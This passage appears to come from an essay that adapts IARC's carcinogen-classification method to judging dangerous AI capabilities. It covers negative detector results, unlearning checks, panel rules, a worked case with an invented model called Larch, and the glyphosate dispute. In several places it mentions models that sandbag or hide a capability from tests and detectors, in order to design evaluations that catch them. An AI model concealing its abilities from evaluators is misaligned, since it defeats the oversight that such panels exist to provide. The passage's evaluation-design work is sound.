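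The panel should also discount one test at a time, as IARC discounts one tumour site at a time. Suppose the direct evidence is inadequate, but the model did well on two independently built benchmarks. That is sufficient proxy evidence, and the verdict is 2B. If researchers then show that the model had memorised one of them, the remaining success is only limited proxy evidence, and the verdict falls to Group 3. If the model had also done well on a third such benchmark, the verdict would stay at 2B.

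### "We found no such feature"

A developer might report that it searched a model for signs of hacking ability and found none. By IARC's standard, this would be inadequate evidence, so the verdict would not change. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why that is usually reasonable.

Suppose a panel thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has the capability, and researchers have a detector that flags 60% of capable models and 5% of incapable ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 300 would be capable, and the detector would miss 120 of them. It would also find nothing in 665 of the 700 incapable models. Of the 785 models in which it finds nothing, 120, or about 15%, would be capable.

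The search has halved the probability, but a 15% chance that a model can break into well-defended systems is still far too high to dismiss. If the detector had found something, the probability would have risen to about 84%.

| Share of capable models that the detector catches | Probability of capability if it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

To bring the probability below 5%, the detector would have to catch more than 88% of capable models. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would have to test it on at least 25 independent capable models, even if it caught every one. OpenAI's Critical-rated models may be too closely related to count as independent.

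A detector's average performance can also be misleading. The panel needs to know how well the detector works on capable models that failed the behavioural tests, because those are the models the panel might wrongly clear. Some of them may have learned to hide the skill, and whatever hides it from a test might also hide it from the detector. If the detector caught only 20% of these models, a negative result would lower the 30% only to about 27%.

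How much a second detector helps depends on whether it makes the same errors as the first. If two 60% detectors both find nothing, the probability falls to about 7% when their errors are independent, but stays at 15% when they always make the same errors. Lists of features from sparse autoencoders are especially weak support for a negative claim because they miss many rare features. If a search had only a 9% chance of finding a hacking feature in a capable model, an empty result would lower the probability from 30% to 29%.

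A detector that caught 99% of capable models would deserve more credit than a grade of "inadequate". The panel could adapt IARC's sentence for well-studied agents. If a model fails a range of proxy tests despite strong elicitation, and a detector with a proven record also finds nothing, the panel could describe the model as well tested and without evidence of the capability. The verdict would still be "not classifiable", but readers could tell this model apart from one that nobody had examined.

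### "Training removed the knowledge"

Developers can train a model to forget dangerous material, a process called unlearning. If the model then fails questions about the material, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but not show it, like the sandbagging models in the auditing game.

To find out, researchers can use the same comparison as for any model that improves after further training. They give a few related examples to the model and to a similar one never trained on the material, then ask questions the examples don't answer. These figures are again illustrative.

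| | Score before | Score after 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model after unlearning | 5% | 60% |
| Similar model that never saw the material | 5% | 12% |

The two models look identical until researchers retrain them. Retraining added 7 points to the score of the model that never saw the material, so most of the other model's 55-point gain probably came from knowledge it still had. If both had risen to 12%, the developer's claim would be much more believable, at least for retraining on 50 examples. Someone with the weights could retrain on thousands, so the developer should say how much retraining the unlearning withstood.

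Internal evidence is better at disproving a claim that dangerous knowledge was removed than at proving one. If a probe can still read the dangerous facts from the model's activations, and the same kind of probe fails on the model that never saw them, the information is still in the model. If a small change to the activations makes the model give the supposedly forgotten answers, it can still use that information. If neither method finds anything, the developer only has another negative result, with all the weaknesses of the hacking detector.

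Forgetting facts also doesn't necessarily remove a capability, because a model with a search tool can look up a published protocol, and a user can paste it into the conversation. Testers should therefore give the model the documents and tools that a real user would have. Unlearning should help most when the material is hard to find elsewhere. Hacking seems a poor candidate for unlearning because it depends heavily on general programming skill, which a developer will want to keep.

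A removal claim doesn't fit IARC's rule for discounting, because it doesn't explain away any success. The developer is claiming that training has produced a different model, which the panel should evaluate separately. If the new model fails realistic tests even after a determined attempt to restore the knowledge, the direct evidence may suggest that the capability is absent. The panel can then give the new model a lower verdict than the original without relying on internal evidence. If retraining easily restores the capability, the new model still belongs to the same class as the original. The original keeps its own verdict, which matters if anyone else has a copy of its weights.

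## Running the panel and writing the verdict

Before an IARC Working Group meets, its members draft summaries of the studies and review drafts they did not work on. The group then meets for about eight days. IARC divides the members into four subgroups. Three assess the streams of evidence, and the fourth describes the agent and how people encounter it. Each subgroup revises its drafts and proposes a grade. The whole group then challenges the drafts and settles the grades, and the chair uses the table to propose a verdict.

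Many IARC panel members have published research on the agent they are judging. IARC wants that expertise, but it requires someone unconnected with a study to lead the discussion of it. An AI panel could use the same rule, so that researchers who found a circuit in a model would not also present it for grading.

### Who may grade

Experts must declare their financial interests, research funding and public positions on the subject before IARC invites them. An expert with a conflict of interest but essential knowledge can attend as an Invited Specialist. Invited Specialists join the discussions and may help to describe exposure, but they don't write about the cancer data or take part in the grading. IARC publishes everyone's names and interests about two months before the meeting so that outsiders can point out omissions. It also forbids lobbying.

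| IARC role | Speaks | Grades | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group member | Yes | Yes | Outside expert with no stake in the model |
| Invited Specialist | Yes | No | The developer's own researchers |
| Health agency representative | When the chair allows | No | Staff of a government AI institute |
| Observer | When the chair allows | No | Other developers, campaign groups |
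| IARC Secretariat | Yes | Only explains the rules | The panel's staff |

The group aims for consensus, which IARC defines as broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity. If members interpret the science very differently, the published volume may summarise the alternative views, the reasons for them and how much support each had. The group also writes a rationale that gives the main arguments and the grade for each stream and identifies the pivotal evidence.

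### What has to change for AI

IARC normally reviews only public studies. For pesticides and medicines, it works through regulators to give companies a chance to make unpublished studies public. A Working Group can use such a study only if enough information is public to judge its quality and results and to check for selective reporting.

A developer can't meet that standard by publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because anyone could then use it. The panel's staff could instead run the decisive experiments on the developer's machines. The developer should also hand over a log of every relevant experiment, including the failures, since a panel that sees only the successes can't tell how many features the researchers tried. The published verdict could describe the methods and results and state what the panel withheld. Outsiders still couldn't repeat the work, so a second team that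 the developer doesn't choose should repeat any internal experiment that would change the verdict.

IARC's process is also too slow for this work. IARC names the agents about a year before a meeting and aims to publish the full volume about nine months after it. On that timetable, a panel that started when OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating in September 2026 would publish its full reasoning in mid-2028. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within about two months.

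The eight-day meeting isn't the main cause of the delay. A standing panel could declare its interests once a year and agree on markers, controls and passing scores before a model arrives. Each verdict should name the model version and the tools the model had. The panel should reopen the verdict if the model gets further training or better tools, or if a new elicitation method appears.

The shortage of experts may be harder to fix, because many of the people who can examine a large model's internals work for companies that build such models. Not every panel member needs that skill, though. A statistician can judge whether a probe beat its controls, and a security expert can judge whether the test programs resemble real software. The organisers could first test the team that runs the experiments on models whose abilities are already known, as in the auditing game for sandbagging. A team that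 got only two of five models right would not be ready to supply strong evidence.

There are some openings for outside review. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised that, by 31 December 2026, each will have its own team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

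These commitments implement a voluntary accord, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The announced terms concern controls and compliance, and don't promise outsiders access to weights or a say in capability verdicts. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors, although her own firm sells AI assessments. Under IARC's rules, an auditor paid by the company whose product is under review would have to declare that interest, and might be limited to informing the panel. An auditor with good access could still check the experiment log or repeat one of the experiments.

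### A worked case

Suppose a panel has to judge whether an invented model called Larch meets the threshold of being able to find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them without a human directing each step. All the figures are illustrative.

| Stream | Findings | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Direct behavioural | Larch breaks into a realistic network in 3 of 20 attempts, but testers gave it hints in two of the three | Limited |
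| Proxy behavioural | It beats the score that the panel set in advance on two independently built exploit benchmarks | Sufficient |
| Internal | Deleting its flaw-to-exploit link cuts success on short programs from 60% to 15% and spares ordinary programming, but researchers used only one dataset | Limited |

These grades put Larch in Group 2A, "probably capable". The next table changes one grade at a time and keeps the other two fixed. It uses the stricter conditions for AI, under which strong internal evidence must come from the model being assessed.

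| Change | New verdict |
|---|---|
| Direct evidence becomes sufficient | 1 |
| Direct evidence becomes inadequate | 2B |
| Direct evidence suggests absence | 3 |
| Proxy evidence becomes limited or inadequate | 2B |
| Internal evidence becomes inadequate | 2A |
| Internal evidence becomes strong, but in another model | 2A |
| Internal evidence becomes strong, on isolated inputs | 2A |
| Internal evidence becomes strong, during a realistic task | 1, if the panel chooses |
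| Strong internal evidence shows that shortcuts explain the benchmark scores | 2B |

Any change to the direct grade changes the verdict, but most changes to the internal grade don't. For example, if researchers repeated the deletion on a second dataset and met the other tests for strong evidence, Larch would still be in Group 2A.

But that work would make the verdict more secure. Suppose the panel later learns that one benchmark had leaked into Larch's training data, so the proxy evidence falls to limited. The verdict would drop to 2B if the internal evidence were also limited, but strong internal evidence on isolated inputs would keep it at 2A. That strong evidence would also keep the verdict at 2A if the direct evidence fell to inadequate while the proxy evidence remained sufficient. If both behavioural grades fell to inadequate, IARC's own table would still allow 2B on the strong internal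 evidence alone. The stricter conditions for AI also require some support from the model's behaviour, so Larch would be "not classifiable" under those conditions.

When direct evidence suggests a capability is absent, the verdict of 3 is less certain. The equivalent case for IARC is good negative studies in people combined with clear tumours in animals. IARC's table doesn't list that combination, and unlisted combinations go into Group 3. But IARC's written description of Group 2B could also cover it, because sufficient animal evidence is one of the three findings that can put an agent there. An AI panel should settle which verdict applies before it has a real case, since a developer will prefer the lower one.

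To find out whether Larch belongs in Group 1, the testers should first repeat the network attack without hints. If Larch can succeed unaided in 10% of independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 new ones. An internal experiment on the same network would probably be less conclusive. Suppose researchers block the flaw-to-exploit link and Larch then fails 20 times in a row. If the blocking made no difference and three of the 40 attempts were going to succeed anyway, all three would be among the 20 unblocked attempts about 12% of the time. Researchers could learn more from each attempt by recording how far Larch gets before it fails.

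### The draft rationale

The panel's published reasoning on Larch might read as follows.

> The panel classified Larch 1.3 as probably capable of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Larch had a tool for running code and 24 hours per attempt. The pivotal evidence was Larch's performance on two independently built exploit benchmarks and its three successful attacks in 20 attempts on a realistic network. The panel graded the attacks as limited evidence because testers gave hints in two of them and may have left useful files from an earlier attempt in the third. Experiments suggested that Larch uses an internal representation of a flaw when it writes an exploit. The panel graded this evidence as limited because it came from one dataset, and the finding did not affect the verdict. Four of the 15 members favoured Group 1 because they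 considered the attack without hints sufficient evidence. They thought leftover files could not explain a success with so many steps. This verdict concerns what Larch can do, not the risk from Larch as customers use it. The panel will reconsider it after a new run of 20 attacks without hints, or sooner if a benchmark proves to have leaked or the developer trains Larch further.

The sentence saying that the internal evidence didn't affect the verdict is important because readers who see an interpretability experiment in a rationale may assume it was decisive. The account of the dissent also helps the developer and its critics by identifying the disputed fact and the test that could resolve it.

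### Glyphosate

In 2015 IARC placed glyphosate, the most widely used weedkiller, in Group 2A. IARC found limited evidence linking glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, sufficient evidence of cancer in animals, and strong evidence of genotoxicity and oxidative stress. The European Union reviewed much of the same evidence and decided against classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues explain the difference in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (2017). They worked for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and had taken part in the EU evaluation, so this is one side's account. Both sides saw a statistical association in the human studies. The EU's experts gave more weight to a cohort study, which had followed people over time and had not confirmed the link. Most of them considered the evidence too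 weak to support a classification.

For the animal evidence, IARC relied on public summaries of company studies, while the EU had the full reports and five additional valid studies. The table shows how many male mice developed haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, in the four mouse studies that the EU accepted, of which IARC had only the first two.

| Study | No glyphosate | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose | Highest daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) |
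|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 49 | 1 of 50 | 0 of 49 | 4,841 |
| 1993 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 1,000 |
| 1997 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 4,348 |
| 2009 | 2 of 51 | 1 of 51 | 2 of 51 | 1 of 51 | 810 |

The choice of statistical test also mattered. In the 1993 study, all four tumours were in the high-dose group. If glyphosate had no effect and the tumours could have appeared in any of the 200 mice, this would happen only about 0.4% of the time, so a trend test, which uses all the groups, finds a significant increase. Comparing only the high-dose and untreated mice gives a probability of about 6%, which is above the usual 5% cut-off.

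IARC gave weight to the trend in the 1993 study and to a trend in kidney tumours in the 1983 study. The EU's evaluators discounted both because the direct comparisons were not significant. They added that the 1993 result was within the normal range for that laboratory's untreated mice, and that the kidney tumours had increased only at a dose nearly five times the recommended maximum, at which general poisoning could have caused them.

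The two bodies disagreed about mechanism for similar reasons. Tarazona and colleagues report that IARC counted signs of DNA damage in 5 of 11 studies of live mammals, all after injections into the abdomen. The EU's evaluators attributed the damage in such studies to near-lethal doses, which kill cells and can break their DNA as a side effect. Similarly, an AI intervention can lower a hacking score by damaging the whole model.

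IARC also evaluated glyphosate together with the commercial products that contain it. The EU assessed glyphosate by itself, found it not genotoxic, and said it could not rule out genotoxicity for some of the products. An AI panel could create the same confusion if some members judged a bare model and others judged a model equipped with hacking tools.

Under the rules of the time, limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence were enough for IARC to reach Group 2A without the strong mechanistic evidence. Under the current rules, the mechanistic evidence would matter a lot to anyone who accepted only part of the EU's critique. The table below roughly translates the EU's conclusions into IARC's grades and assumes that the strong mechanistic evidence did not come from exposed people.

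| Reading of the evidence | Human | Animal | Mechanistic | Verdict under the current table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC's | Limited | Sufficient | Strong | 2A |
| IARC's, except on animals | Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2A |
| The EU's, except on people | Limited | Less than sufficient | Not strong | 2B |
| The EU's | Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Not strong | 3 |

So two panels could follow the same table and still reach verdicts two groups apart. They could use the table to find which grades they disagreed about, but not to settle who was right.

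Two recent US reviews show what can happen without grades. In November 2026 the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) published reviews of the human and animal studies. It had planned to reach formal conclusions about the level of evidence, but NIEHS's *Protocol Development* explains that it dropped this step when it decided to write journal articles instead. The reviews reported an association with blood cancers in people and carcinogenic effects in animals. For the human studies, they added that "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out".

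Readers graded the evidence themselves. In Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026), the public health professor Cynthia Curl took the reviews to show sufficient evidence in animals and "probable evidence in humans". A sceptical blog post, *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026), called the lymphoma results "very solidly null", partly because the two studies that NIEHS rated highest found no association. NIEHS's wording on chance is close to IARC's definition of limited evidence, which is weaker than Curl's reading and stronger than the blogger's. *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reports that the EPA, which has long considered glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer, expects to finish an updated risk assessment in early 2027.

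### Criticism of IARC's method

Critics often complain that people read hazard labels as statements about risk. FoodNavigator's *EFSA defends its stance on glyphosate as the war of words continues* (2016) quotes a letter in which the head of EFSA pointed out that IARC had put glyphosate, red meat and frying food at high temperatures in the same category. He added that the classifications are only one part of the information used in a risk assessment. IARC agrees and includes almost the same statement in its rules.

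That agreement doesn't help someone who sees only the words "probably carcinogenic" in a headline. IARC can't control headlines, but it did choose those words, and an AI panel can choose better ones. "Probably capable" at least describes an ability, and the panel could publish it alongside a separate statement of who can use the model and with what safeguards.

Critics also argue that the method gives too much power to a few experts. After the glyphosate verdict, members of the US Congress suggested that Christopher Portier, an Invited Specialist, had improperly influenced it. IARC's director replied that he knew of no factual basis for this (IARC, 2018). Domel, writing for the Texas Farm Bureau, quotes the director as saying that Portier was not in the group responsible for the evaluation. That answers the charge that he helped decide the grades, but what he said in the discussions could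 still have changed members' minds, and IARC invites specialists partly for that purpose.

In 2017 Reuters reported that IARC had edited "non-carcinogenic" findings out of drafts of its glyphosate review. IARC (2017) rejected the claims as false. It noted that observers can see all the drafts, and that the observer from Monsanto, which made the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup, had said the meeting followed IARC's procedures. IARC doesn't publish drafts because they could mislead readers about what the group finally agreed. IARC also reported that members felt under pressure to respond to allegations about their discussions.

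Those are good reasons to keep early wording private, but weaker reasons to hide changes in the grades. An AI panel could publish each subgroup's proposed grade alongside the grade the plenary adopted, with a sentence explaining any difference. Readers would then see where discretion had affected a grade, and no member would have to defend an early draft.

The rule that evidence must be public also has a drawback. Aaron Blair, a member of the glyphosate Working Group, had also worked on the Agricultural Health Study, a large US study of pesticide users. Domel writes that Blair reportedly told Reuters that the study's unpublished data would have altered IARC's analysis. The Working Group couldn't use results that outsiders couldn't check, so its verdict left out some evidence that one of its members knew about. Most of the best evidence about AI is private, so the same rule would exclude far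 more of it.

*IARC Monographs*, a commentary by scientists from several disciplines, examined earlier criticisms of this kind and found them unconvincing. It argues that the process hasn't necessarily failed just because individual scientists disagree with some verdicts. That is true, but it also means that a disputed verdict can't show whether the process works. A direct test would be to give two separate groups the same evidence and compare their grades. This would be a lot of work for a chemical with thousands of studies, but an AI panel could do it regularly because it would have less evidence to review. If two groups often disagreed about whether internal evidence was strong, the panel should rewrite its criteria before it lets that grade change a verdict.

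### Explicit probabilities

Instead of a table, a panel could estimate the probability that a model has the capability. This would avoid sharp boundaries, because slightly better evidence would produce a slightly higher number. It would also be more useful to people who have to act on the verdict. A government can't tell whether IARC's "probably" is closer to 55% or 95%, and it might need precautions against a sufficiently harmful capability even at 10%.

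The numbers to put in are hard to find. Suppose the panel starts with a 30% chance that Larch has the capability and judges the network results four times as likely if Larch has it as if it doesn't, the benchmark scores three times and the internal finding twice. If the three are independent, the panel multiplies the starting odds of 3 to 7 by 24 and gets a probability of 91%. But the results probably overlap, because all three partly reflect programming skill. If the benchmarks add a factor of only 1.5 once the panel knows the network results, and the internal finding then adds 1.2, the probability is 76%. Nobody has the reference models needed to choose between those sets of factors.

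The table avoids this problem by limiting how far internal evidence can move a verdict, whatever factor a researcher proposes. But it leaves out uncertainty that the panel could easily report. As a reasonable compromise, each member could write down a probability before and after the plenary, and the panel could publish the range beside the verdict.

The panel could later check how good those estimates were. If the model turned out to have the capability, a member who had said 80% would have a squared error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and a member who had said 30% would have one of 0.49. Averaging each member's errors over many verdicts would show whose judgement to trust. However, the panel could mostly score only cases where the model had the capability, because a successful attack can prove that a capability is present, while a lack of successes seldom proves that it is absent.

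### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. A company that wanted to release Larch might claim that customers couldn't use it to break into well-defended networks. To support that claim, the company would need evidence that Larch lacks the ability, that its safeguards block such requests, or that the company would detect an attack in time to stop it.

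Safety cases cover matters that a capability verdict leaves out, including safeguards and access. They also treat missing evidence differently. If a model fails every test and the panel can't rule out sandbagging, the verdict under IARC's table is "not classifiable", which a careless reader may take as permission to release the model. In a safety case, the developer would still have to show that the model lacks the ability or that something else prevents the harm, and searching for hacking features and finding none would not be enough.

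The main weakness is that the developer usually writes the argument. The developer can choose the claims that are easiest to defend, and reviewers have to notice what is missing. Each case may also have a different structure, which makes it hard to compare two models. Under IARC's method, the graders answer the same questions about every agent, and they don't sell the agents they grade.

The two methods can work together if the panel gives its verdict first. If the panel placed Larch in Group 2A, the developer could no longer argue that the model lacks the ability, and the safety case would have to depend on safeguards and monitoring. If the panel placed Larch in Group 3, the developer could try to argue that the model lacks the ability, but would need direct evidence suggesting absence and couldn't cite the verdict as proof.
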